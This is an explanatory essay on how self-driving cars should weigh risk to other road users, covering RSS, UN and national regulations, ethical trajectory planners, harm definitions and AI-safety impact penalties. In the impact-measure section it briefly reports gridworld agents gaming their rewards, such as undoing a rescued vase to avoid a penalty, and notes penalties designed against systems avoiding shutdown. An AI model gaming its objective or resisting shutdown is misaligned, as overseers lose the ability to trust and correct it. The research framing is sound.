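Edwin Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, objects in the Axios article *"Do no harm" is a poor standard for self-driving cars* that a car can stay within the rules and still make the road more dangerous. A car that changes lanes rapidly endangers the people it cuts off, who may prevent a crash by making room. A timid car can also cause problems. Olson argues that a good driver considers these effects and, for example, doesn't stop abruptly at a light that has just turned red when a fast car is close behind.

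The objection applies only partly to RSS, which already requires a car to compensate for other people's mistakes when it legally can. But it does apply to how RSS treats the driver behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered also requiring a car to speed up slightly when somebody approached fast from behind. If the car ahead was braking at the same time, the car in the middle would be required both to accelerate and to brake. To resolve the conflict, the software would have to consider all the cars together, which would take more computing and a different proof. RSS is easier to verify partly because it requires less of a car being approached from behind.

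This matters for the hard braking in the earlier table, which led to many rear-end crashes. RSS limits how hard a front car may brake when the gap behind is unsafe, but within that limit it leaves open whether the car should brake less and accept a slightly higher risk of hitting the obstacle. Developers who want to protect the driver behind must add that aim to the car's design themselves.

Olson's standard is better as a goal but harder to use as a test. Two engineers with the same data can agree on whether a car kept 83 metres from the one ahead but may disagree about whether it drove considerately. A developer can set strict limits for dangers that software can measure and also assess more broadly how the car's driving affects surrounding traffic.

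### What the law requires

International rules already forbid a self-driving car to avoid one collision by causing another. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The system must avoid a collision "if a collision can be safely avoided without causing another one". This requirement is very close to the last RSS rule.

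The regulation also has detailed conditions for an *evasive lane crossing*, an emergency manoeuvre that takes the car over a lane marking. It applies when the car can't avoid a collision by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. The main conditions are:

- The car must have enough information about what is in front of it, beside it and behind it.
- Crossing must be "at least as safe to the vehicle occupants and other road users" as braking.
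- The car must not cause a collision with anyone "in the predicted path of the vehicle".
- No vehicle in the other lane may be "forced to unmanageably decelerate".

The system must also aim to avoid such a crossing if its sensors could have detected the danger before it became an emergency. This requirement discourages planning software that brakes late and then treats a swerve as the only option.

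The comparison with braking gives neighbouring vehicles the most protection, because it covers the safety of other road users whether or not the car touches them. A swerve that saved the car but was likely to send a neighbouring vehicle into a barrier would fail this comparison. The condition about the predicted path is narrower and could allow that swerve.

"Unmanageably" is vague. For an ordinary lane change, the regulation sets numerical limits. The approaching driver must not have to brake at more than 3 metres per second squared, and must stay at least one second's travel behind. Suppose the self-driving car is travelling at 25 metres per second and the approaching driver at 35. If that driver starts braking 0.4 seconds after the car crosses the line, the gap shrinks by 4 metres before they brake and by about 17 metres while they do. One second's travel at the self-driving car's speed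 adds another 25 metres, so the driver has to be at least 46 metres back when the car crosses the line. The section on evasive crossings has no corresponding figure, so a manufacturer has to persuade the body testing the car that other drivers could cope.

In June 2026 the UN extended its rules to automated driving in general. *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), a note from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, reports that the commission's committees adopted a new UN Regulation and established a global technical regulation (GTR). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26. Under the agreement behind the GTR, each country decides how to bring it into its own law.

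Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the draft global regulation: "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Unlike a ban on having a collision, a ban on causing one could cover a crash that the car provokes without touching anyone. But the draft sets no numerical limits on performance. According to UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

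How regulators interpret "cause" will therefore matter. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from an engineers' association, would require manufacturers to investigate the root cause of any collision involving the system during real-road testing. If the system played a role, they would have to show before approval how they had dealt with it. A car can play a role without being hit, but an investigation would start only if somebody counted the crash as involving the car. In October 2026 officials began workshops on how to apply the new rules, and they have started planning amendments.

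An automated driving system must also drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Regulation 157 uses a similar standard, a "competent and careful human driver", for situations that its specific requirements don't cover. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes that manufacturers explain how they apply this standard, whether by comparing the car with a model of a driver or in some other way. The choice affects how evasive manoeuvres are assessed. The driver models suggested under Regulation 157 can brake but not swerve, so they can't be used to judge whether a careful person would have changed lanes.

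Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. A careful driver doesn't knowingly force another car off the road, so an automated car that did this as a strategy would fall short of that standard even if it rarely crashed itself. The principles must also aim to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without automated vehicles. That aim covers every crash, including those between other cars that the automated vehicle never touched.

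## Weighing the risk to everyone on the road

A fixed rule either allows a manoeuvre or forbids it. If it allows two paths, it doesn't help the planner choose the one that is safer for other people. Developers can instead have the planner estimate how much danger each path creates for every person nearby and include that danger in the score it uses to compare paths.

A planner that minimises the total risk to everyone on the road could scrape another car lightly to avoid hitting a child, but it could also endanger a bystander if that made the total slightly lower.

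### Turning danger into a number

Goodall's objective multiplied the severity of each outcome by its probability, and engineers usually call that product *risk*. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) measures harm on a scale from 0, when nobody is hurt, to 1, the worst possible injury. A 10% chance of a crash with a harm of 0.2 is a risk of 0.02, and so is a 2.5% chance of a crash with a harm of 0.8.

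The planner uses a neural network to predict where each of the other road users will probably go and how far they might stray from that prediction. It then calculates the chance that its car will collide with each of them at each moment along each candidate path. It multiplies that chance by the expected harm and keeps the highest result, so each person has one risk figure per path. It doesn't add up the figures for successive moments because they may all describe the same crash.

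The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the crash changes a person's velocity. For road user A, hit by road user B, the change is

Δ*v* = *m*_B/(*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos *α*)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which the two come together. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 15 metres per second hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 14.3 metres per second and the car's by only 0.7. If the car hits a parked car of the same mass, each changes by 7.5.

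Geisslinger and colleagues used US crash records to turn these changes into a probability of serious injury, with separate curves for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender.

### Five principles in one planner

Simply adding up everyone's risk, as Goodall's objective does, can hide a very high risk to one person, so Geisslinger and colleagues combine several principles. The part of their cost that covers risk is

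*J* = *w*_B*J*_B + *w*_E*J*_E + *w*_M*J*_M − *w*_B*J*_R

where each *w* is a weight that the designer chooses.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| *J*_B, overall risk | The average risk to all road users, including the car's own passengers |
| *J*_E, equality | The average difference in risk between one road user and another |
| *J*_M, the worst-off | The greatest harm anyone might suffer, however unlikely |
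| *J*_R, responsibility | A discount on the risk to people who helped create the danger |

The fifth principle sets a maximum acceptable risk. The planner may choose a path above this limit only if every path exceeds it. For example, the car stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would be too risky. The planner normally weighs risk against comfort and progress, but if no path is acceptable, it considers only risk.

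The responsibility discount is meant to discourage people from doing things like stepping in front of a car because they know it will stop. It also shows how a small error in a cost function could make a car dangerous. In the 2022 version of the formula, the overall risk is an average, but the discounts are added up. With ten road users, each person's risk has a weight of one tenth. A discount of 0.2 would change that weight to minus one tenth, and the planner would rate a plan as better if it put that person in more danger. The accompanying explanation makes clear that this isn't intended, and dividing the discounts by the number of road users would fix it.

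Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others written to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard one that ignored risk. The ethical planner gave equal weight to all its principles except responsibility, which the test left out because the simulated road users didn't react to the car.

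Geisslinger and colleagues looked at the 100 highest risk estimates for each group of people. The ethical planner kept its own car about as safe as the selfish planner did, while the risks to other road users were significantly lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. The simulated crashes support the ethical planner less strongly, because the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under both planners. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. However, the crashes are a more independent test than the risk estimates, which the ethical planner was built to reduce.

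A more basic limitation is that the planner calculates only the risk of collisions with the automated car itself, so it leaves out non-contact crashes.

### The weight at which the choice flips

The example of the plank on the motorway shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a planner estimates the following risks, this time including non-contact crashes. The figures are invented.

| Path | Who is at risk | Chance of a crash | Harm | Risk |
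|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | The car's passengers | 20% | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Brake | The driver behind | 2% | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Swerve | The car's passengers | 2% | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| Swerve | The driver in the next lane | 5% | 0.40 | 0.020 |

Let the cost of a path be the passengers' risk plus *w* times the risk to everyone else. Braking costs 0.020 + 0.002*w*, and swerving costs 0.004 + 0.020*w*. If *w* is 0, the planner ignores other people and swerves. If *w* is 0.5, swerving still wins, at 0.014 to 0.021. If *w* is 1, so that everyone counts equally, the planner brakes, because braking costs 0.022 and swerving 0.024. The two costs are equal when

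*w* = (0.020 − 0.004)/(0.020 − 0.002) ≈ 0.89

So a planner that values other people's safety at 85% of its passengers' safety swerves, and one that values it at 95% brakes.

The estimates matter as much as the weight. If the neighbour's chance of crashing is 4% instead of 5%, the weighted risk of swerving is 0.004 + 0.016*w*, and the planner's choice changes at a weight of about 1.14. It therefore swerves even if it gives everyone equal weight. Forecasts of how startled drivers react are unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish 4% from 5%.

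If the planner counts only collisions with its own car, it leaves out the neighbour's risk. The penalty for swerving is then 0.004 whatever the weight *w*, and the penalty for braking is always at least 0.020, so no value of *w* would make the car brake.

The other principles don't all protect the neighbour either. The equality term also favours swerving in the 4% version, because braking leaves nearly all the risk with the passengers. The term for the worst-off favours braking, because the worst possible harm is 0.40 if the car swerves and 0.10 if it brakes. But that term ignores probability, so it would count just as heavily against swerving even if the neighbour's chance of crashing were one in a million.

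Manufacturers have a commercial reason to choose a low *w*, because buyers may prefer a car that puts them first. Goodall warns that a manufacturer could hide such a preference inside a neural network, where only long-term crash trends might reveal it. A planner with an explicit weight is easier to inspect if the manufacturer discloses the weight.

### Risk from the other driver's point of view

The planner built by Geisslinger and colleagues estimates everyone's risk from the information available to the automated car. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) that this can miss part of the danger. Suppose the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and then cuts in. The car's calculations include its planned path, so they may rate the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver has had no warning and may feel in serious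 danger.

Their planner therefore estimates two collision risks for each other road user. The first is the risk from the automated car's perspective, including uncertainty about where the other person will go. The second is the risk of the same collision from that person's perspective, including their uncertainty about the car. An *egoistic* planner minimises only the first risk, an *altruistic* planner minimises only the second, and a *collective* planner minimises the average of the two. All three also try to keep the car on its route and at its target speed.

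The researchers ran the planners in 683 scenarios: 547 at a T-junction, 71 at a merge and 65 based on recordings of a US highway. Models of how well people can predict an automated car are still at an early stage, so the researchers set this uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high.

The collective planner reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic planner, and increased the risk to its own car by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic planner had the highest overall risk. Compared with the collective planner, it put its own car in much more danger without consistently making other people much safer.

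The effect on progress depended on the setting. The table gives the average distance travelled, shown as a range where that average varied with the other drivers' uncertainty.

| Setting | Egoistic | Collective | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction | 52.3 m | 51.7–52.0 m | 46.4–51.2 m |
| Merge | 92.6 m | 91.6–94.2 m | 91.0–99.7 m |
| Highway | 109.0 m | 108.2–109.5 m | 101.4–110.0 m |

At the T-junction, the egoistic planner was the most efficient. It tended to turn in front of an approaching car, while the other two tended to wait for that car to pass. But the collective planner's average distance was less than a metre shorter, so considering others reduced its efficiency very little. The simulated traffic couldn't react, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real driver would have had to brake for the egoistic car.

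In the merge, when the altruistic planner assumed that other drivers could predict its movements well, it travelled furthest but also drove closest to them. It was 7.8 metres from the nearest vehicle on average, compared with 9.3 metres for the egoistic planner. A planner that accounts only for how dangerous it looks to other people can drive more aggressively if it assumes they can predict its movements. If that assumption is wrong, they are in more danger than the planner calculates.

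Tolksdorf and colleagues also assume that the car's movements don't affect the risk of a crash between other road users, so none of their three costs includes non-contact crashes. Still, their method assigns a higher cost to manoeuvres that other people can't predict, and these can cause such crashes.

Developers can also let training find the weight. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total risk below a limit. If *G* is the expected reward, *D* the expected total risk and *η* the limit, training maximises

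*G* − *λ*(*D* − *η*)

and adjusts the weight *λ* as it goes. Whenever the policy exceeds the limit, *λ* rises and risk counts for more. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the training repeats them more often than uneventful ones. Li and Okhrin report that the policy reduced risk more than the methods they compared it with while still driving well. But its risk estimates, which follow those of Geisslinger and colleagues, also cover only collisions with the automated car. And a limit on total risk still leaves open who should bear it.

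### Moving danger onto a bystander

In the 4% version of the plank example, swerving shifts 0.016 of risk from the passengers to the neighbour. The total risk falls slightly, but only because the driver behind is no longer in danger.

Supporters of minimising total risk can reply that everybody's safety counts equally. Most people sometimes ride in cars and sometimes travel near them, so if every car minimised the total, most people would be safer over a lifetime. But pedestrians and cyclists who never ride in such cars might not share the benefit. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that a system can reduce the total number of crashes while shifting risk from people in vehicles to people outside them.

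Philosophers also disagree about whether it matters how the harm comes about. Under the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, but not as a means to it. Causing the neighbour's crash could therefore be permissible as a side effect of the swerve, but not if the plan depends on the crash. Adding up the risks does not distinguish between these cases if the probabilities and injuries are the same.

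Paulo and Kirchmair, whose 2025 book on self-driving dilemmas Hölzer reviews, similarly argue that it is permissible to redirect a car to avoid a greater harm, but not to actively sacrifice anyone to prevent that harm. Hölzer replies that philosophers have never agreed on why these cases differ, and that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the trolley problem famous, later gave up the view that redirecting the danger is permissible. Hölzer would make braking, with no evasive manoeuvre, the default in a crash.

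Combining principles doesn't settle the dispute. In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner built by Geisslinger and colleagues. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, the criticism is that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context, and that these can directly oppose each other in certain situations. They do in the plank example, where equality favours swerving and concern for the worst-off favours braking.

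Adding up harm can also penalise people for being careful. Goodall notes that a car minimising injuries would choose to hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without. The harm model used by Geisslinger and colleagues does not account for helmets, so it avoids that particular result.

A reasonable compromise is to minimise the total but limit how much extra risk the car may impose on any one bystander. In the plank example, a limit of 0.005 would rule out the swerve at either estimate of the neighbour's chance of crashing. The same limit could still allow a light scrape that saves a child, if the scrape was very unlikely to injure anyone.

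### Harm compared with what would have happened otherwise

A limit on extra risk needs a baseline, which is the risk the bystander would otherwise have faced. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) examine this kind of comparison by asking whether a self-driving car harmed its driver, Bob. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead on a highway and will hit it within 8 seconds, which is less than the 10 seconds the system allows Bob to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, but hitting the other vehicle would have injured him much more severely.

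Under a common definition, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. The car didn't harm Bob by that test, because doing nothing would have been worse. But the definition fails in other cases. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. The definition implies that the heart attack did him no harm, because he would have died anyway.

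Beckers and colleagues give each outcome a *utility*, a number for how good it is for the person, and choose a default utility that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The outcome is worse for them than the default.
- The action, compared with some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one.

A test for causation may hold some facts fixed as they actually happened. Suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car, and the default utility is 1. Bob never actually hit the stationary car. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose the self-driving car had not steered into the fence, Bob would be unhurt, so steering into the fence caused his injury and harmed him.

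The harm counts as *strict* only if the alternative wouldn't actually have turned out worse. Doing nothing would have reduced Bob's utility to 0, so compared with doing nothing, the car harmed him but not strictly, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. If he is right and this alternative is included, the harm was strict. The definition doesn't settle their dispute, but it shows that the dispute is about which alternatives the car should have had.

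In the plank case, the definition supports the objection to moving danger onto a bystander. If the neighbour would have been unhurt whether the car braked or hit the plank, a swerve that sends the neighbour into the barrier does strict harm. A manufacturer can't excuse the swerve by listing only alternatives that are bad for the passengers. The swerve also counts as harm even if the cars never touch, as long as it causes the neighbour's injury.

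The test suggested earlier for deciding which crashes to count replays a simulated crash with the car braking instead of swerving. This test can miss crashes that the swerve caused. Suppose the neighbour hits the barrier because of the swerve, but would otherwise have crashed a second later because of a burst tyre. The replay also ends in a crash, so testers might clear the car, although Beckers and colleagues would still count the swerve as the cause. Testers can reduce this error by checking whether the replay contains the same crash, at the same time and for the same reason.

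This definition gives a yes-or-no answer for a known sequence of events. A planner has to compare uncertain futures, so it would need a version with probabilities, which Beckers and colleagues develop in separate work.

### Germany's rule on unavoidable harm

Germany has written part of this comparison into law. Its Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas, requires them to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one of two legally protected interests, it must consider how important each is, with human life given the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering the life of one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

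Under this rule, a car may not endanger the neighbour's life to save its own bodywork. But the rule doesn't set a value for *w* or expressly settle whether a car may endanger one bystander to protect several people. *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2019) discusses an example of this choice. If a car stays in its lane, three pedestrians in the road each have some chance of being killed or injured. If it turns onto the pavement, one pedestrian there has an 85% chance of injury and a 55% chance of death. A planner that minimised the expected number of people hurt would turn onto the pavement once the chance for each of the three exceeded about 28%, a third of 85%.

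### Whether trolley problems help

Examples like this come from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. Goodall defends studying crash dilemmas because programmers decide months or years ahead, whereas a human driver decides in the moment. In one of Goodall's cases, a bus veers towards an automated car on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on or try to squeeze past. Squeezing past avoids a crash if the bus returns to its lane, but leads to a severe one if it doesn't. The programmer has to decide how to compare these outcomes.

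The Moral Machine experiment put simpler dilemmas to the public online and collected 40 million responses. Its results depend partly on the format of the questions, which required people to choose whom to save. Hölzer describes a smaller study that also let people treat both sides equally. The share who favoured people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%. Paulo and Kirchmair reported that 81.6% still preferred to save the larger number. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and found that the figures appear to be reversed, with 81.6% preferring equal treatment and 17.9% preferring to save more lives. If so, the study undermines the claim that the public clearly wants cars to save the larger group.

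In *The folly of trolleys*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, Roff (2018) argues that trolley problems distract from more important choices. Unlike the person in a trolley problem, who makes one decision with a known outcome, a self-driving car makes a long series of decisions under uncertainty. For example, it may be unable to detect how many people are in the vehicle ahead. It also can't find the morally right answer by optimising, because its designers must first specify what counts as good. Roff would therefore examine which objectives engineers choose and how they trade them off.

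Roff is right that everyday choices matter more than dilemmas. The weight a car gives to other people's risk affects how much room it leaves each time it passes a cyclist, not only what it does in a rare emergency. But dilemmas with realistic probabilities, such as Goodall's bridge example, can help engineers check that weight. Engineers can calculate which path the car would take under their cost function and ask whether they would defend that choice to the person it endangers.

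## Penalising side effects that nobody listed

Engineers have to think of a harm before they can write a reward term for hard braking, a rule about gaps or a formula for injuries. Impact measures are meant for harms that nobody has thought of. They deduct points whenever the system changes the world, so it gains only from changes that earn more points for its task than the penalty takes away.

Researchers developed this method for robots in tiny simulated worlds, where most things stay put unless the robot moves them. It is much less suited to traffic, because every road user keeps changing what the others can do.

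### Task reward minus impact

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

task reward − *β* × *d*(*c*, *b*)

where *c* is the current state of the world and *b*, the *baseline*, is a state to compare it with. The function *d* measures how far apart the two states are, and the weight *β* sets how many points the difference costs.

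They prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. A robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a ban would stop it from making one. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a moment doesn't outweigh the penalty for knocking over a vase.

If a system loses points for every departure from the world's starting state, which is the obvious baseline, it can gain by stopping other people from changing things. In one of the test worlds that Krakovna and colleagues built, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The robot takes the sushi off the belt because nobody can restore the starting state once the customer eats it.

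A designer can instead compare the world with what would have happened if the system had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot leaves it alone. But this baseline can reward a robot for undoing its own good work. In another test, the robot earns points for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counts as a change, and the robot loses points at every step. It therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which researchers call *offsetting*.

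*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline that removes this incentive. At each step, the software compares acting with doing nothing from that step on. It penalises each change only once, so the robot gains nothing by undoing it later. To catch delayed effects, the software has to predict what would happen if the robot took the action and then did nothing more, and what would happen if it did nothing at all.

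### Measuring the difference

One simple measure asks whether the system could still get back to the baseline. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, because neither change is reversible. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*, which measures how many possible states the system has put out of reach:

*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*c*, *s*), 0)

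The sum covers all *N* possible states *s*. In the simplest version, *R*(*b*, *s*) is 1 if the system could get from the baseline to *s* and 0 if it couldn't, and *R*(*c*, *s*) is the same for the current state. Because of the maximum, only losses of reachability count.

Suppose a delivery robot moves on a grid with two rows and three columns. It starts in the top left square and must reach the top right one. The square between them is a flower bed, and driving over it would flatten the flowers permanently. The robot earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. The direct route takes two moves and scores 8, while the detour takes four and scores 6, so without a penalty for side effects the robot drives over the flowers.

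While the flowers are intact, the robot can be in any of the five squares outside the flower bed. Once they are flat, it can be in any of the six. That makes 11 states, all of which the robot can reach from the start. Driving onto the bed puts five of them out of reach, because the robot can't make the flowers grow back, so *d* is 5/11, or about 0.45. The direct route now scores 8 − 0.45*β*, and the robot goes round if *β* is more than 4.4.

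If the robot's task is to fetch a parcel from the middle of the flower bed, one move away, it scores 9 − 0.45*β* for doing so, and it will fetch the parcel as long as *β* is below 19.8. With any weight between 4.4 and 19.8, the robot therefore flattens the flowers only when its task requires it. The designer never mentions flowers in the reward, but the robot's model of the world must distinguish a flat bed from an intact one.

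Turner and colleagues measure impact by goals instead of states. In *attainable utility preservation*, the designer supplies some extra reward functions that stand for other things the system might one day have to do. An action costs points if it changes how well the system could do them:

total reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ|*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

Here *R*(*s*, *a*) is the task reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. *Qᵢ* is the highest score the system could expect on extra goal *i* after that action, and *λ* is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the delivery robot has two extra goals worth one point each, photographing the flowers and returning to its starting square. Flattening the bed makes the photograph impossible but doesn't affect the return trip. The scores change by 1 in total, and they would have added up to 2 if the robot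 had done nothing, so it loses *λ*/2.

The vertical bars mean that the formula penalises gains as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because a system that avoids being switched off can pursue more goals, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from avoiding shutdown.

### Results in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues trained robots with different combinations of baseline and measure. The table shows their results for a version of relative reachability in which states that take longer to reach count for less.

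| Test world | Harmful behaviour | No penalty | Baseline: the start | Baseline: never acting | Baseline: doing nothing from this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking the customer's food | Mostly avoided | Occurred | Avoided | Avoided |
| Vase | Putting the rescued vase back | Avoided | Avoided | Occurred | Avoided |
| Box | Pushing a box into a corner for good | Occurred | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |

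The box world comes from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test environments from 2017. It is the only one of the three worlds in which the penalty prevented harm. In the other two, a robot without a penalty already behaved well most of the time, so those results mainly show which baselines make a robot behave worse. For each world, the researchers tried eight values of *β* and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the robot couldn't observe. A designer worried about unlisted harms couldn't choose *β* this way, because they would have no such score.

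Turner and colleagues ran tests in five worlds. Attainable utility preservation avoided the harm in all five, relative reachability in three and an ordinary learning system in two. Attainable utility preservation used random extra reward functions, and in one world five were enough. In the test closest to traffic, the robot had to avoid bumping into a person pacing back and forth across its route. The penalty protected the person for the same reason it protected a box, because a collision would have changed what the robot could do later. The robots that passed every test had a perfect model of their small world and looked nine steps ahead.

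Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later tried the method in SafeLife, a more complex test environment. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) reports that a single extra reward function worked well there. But *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes impact measures as limited to fairly simple settings such as gridworlds, particularly because they require the system to observe the state of the world. A car can't fully do this, since it can't see behind a parked van, for example. The exact form of relative reachability also compares every state with every other, which is impractical in traffic because just 20 vehicles that could each be in 100 places make 10⁴⁰ states.

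### Doing nothing at 30 metres per second

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that doing nothing isn't always safe. A cleaning robot can stop where it is, but a car whose software does nothing on a highway will probably crash. On a bend with a radius of one kilometre, a car travelling at 30 metres per second with its wheels held straight will be a metre off course after about 45 metres, or 1.5 seconds.

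This undermines the stepwise comparison. To judge a swerve, the software predicts what would happen if the car swerved and then did nothing, and what would happen if it did nothing from the start. Both futures may end with the car off the road, so comparing them gives little information about what the swerve did to the driver in the next lane. Comparing only the next tenth of a second avoids this problem but misses the other driver's crash, which happens later. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge the problem with an example of a car on a winding road. The default, doing nothing, ends in a crash, so the penalty wouldn't discourage the car from spilling coffee inside. They suggest following the road as a better default but say it is hard to define one that works for every task.

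The "never acting" baseline has a different problem in traffic. For a taxi, never acting means staying parked, so the passenger's arrival counts as a change. In theory, the taxi could score best by delivering the passenger, collecting the reward and then driving the passenger back home.

Some offsetting is useful, though, as Lindner and colleagues explain. Someone who opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, or the wind may knock something over. A taxi that blocks a cycle lane to let a passenger out should likewise move off promptly. Under the stepwise baseline, the software predicts what would happen if the taxi did nothing after stopping, so it immediately applies the full penalty for a permanent obstruction, and moving off promptly does not reduce that penalty.

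A penalty on impact can also reward staying parked. Every time a car joins a road, it causes small delays that spread until hundreds of vehicles are in slightly different places. Lindner and colleagues argue that in such sensitive environments a heavy penalty stops the system from acting at all, while a light one may allow real harm. Better prediction makes this problem worse because the system foresees more consequences of every move.

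The size of a change doesn't show whether it is bad. Their example is a chemical plant that loses points for the mass of waste it releases, so it may choose a process that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen. On a road, if only size is measured, a half-second delay for 500 drivers could count as worse than sending one driver into a barrier.

Turner and colleagues suggest finding the weight by starting high and lowering it until the system does its job. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range can be narrow enough to miss. In the flower-bed example, if the way round is muddy and scores 7 points less than the direct route, instead of 2, the useful range shrinks to between 15.4 and 19.8. A designer who starts at 40 and keeps halving will go from 20, where the robot doesn't fetch the parcel, to 10, where it drives over the flowers to avoid the mud.

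Later work answers parts of this critique. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises only changes for the worse, which lets a system do unexpected good but still requires a way to tell better from worse. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the weight automatically for language-model agents, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after safe ones. They warn that this method suits extremely rare catastrophes less well, which matters for driving because nobody would want to set the weight by waiting for crashes.

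### A version for traffic

Traffic researchers have developed a related measure that replaces "doing nothing" with what a road user would normally be expected to do. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, first defined it for a gridworld. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, extended it to continuous movement. The measure scores how far one road user reduces another's safe options:

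*F* = (*V*(expected) − *V*(actual)) / *V*(expected)

*V*(actual) is the range of accelerations, in any direction, that the affected person could choose without a collision, given what the other road user actually does. *V*(expected) is the same range if the other road user makes the expected move instead. A positive score means the road user has taken options away from the affected person, and a negative score means they have added options.

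In the plank example, suppose the car is expected to brake in its lane. If it brakes, 80 of the neighbouring driver's 100 possible manoeuvres are safe. If it swerves, only 48 are, so the swerve scores (80 − 48)/80 = 0.4. If a barrier beside the neighbour rules out 30 of the safe manoeuvres in both cases, braking leaves 50 and swerving leaves 18, so the score rises to (50 − 18)/50 = 0.64. These numbers are invented, but George and colleagues also found in their simulations that restricting someone counts for more when they already have few options.

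Unlike most safety measures used in driving research, this one can register a non-contact crash. In one simulated case, a vehicle cuts across in front of another while a third approaches from behind. The middle vehicle slows and collides with the rear one. The vehicle that cut across touched nobody, but it scores 0.1 for restricting the middle vehicle, and the rear vehicle scores 0.2. Neither score changes if the middle vehicle escapes, so the measure captures the pressure on a driver without requiring a prediction of whether that driver will panic.

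It also shows that slowing down isn't always considerate. When two paths cross, a vehicle that brakes may stay in the other's way for longer. In the case George and colleagues simulated, braking took options away and accelerating restored some.

The choice of expected move matters because a car that makes it always scores zero. If designers decide that a car facing an obstacle should brake as hard as it can, the measure assigns the car no responsibility when another driver hits it from behind. George and colleagues suggest taking expected moves from traffic rules or from RSS, but they consider the choice an open problem that needs input from several fields. They contrast a shopper standing still in a supermarket aisle, which is acceptable, with a driver stopping in a fast lane.

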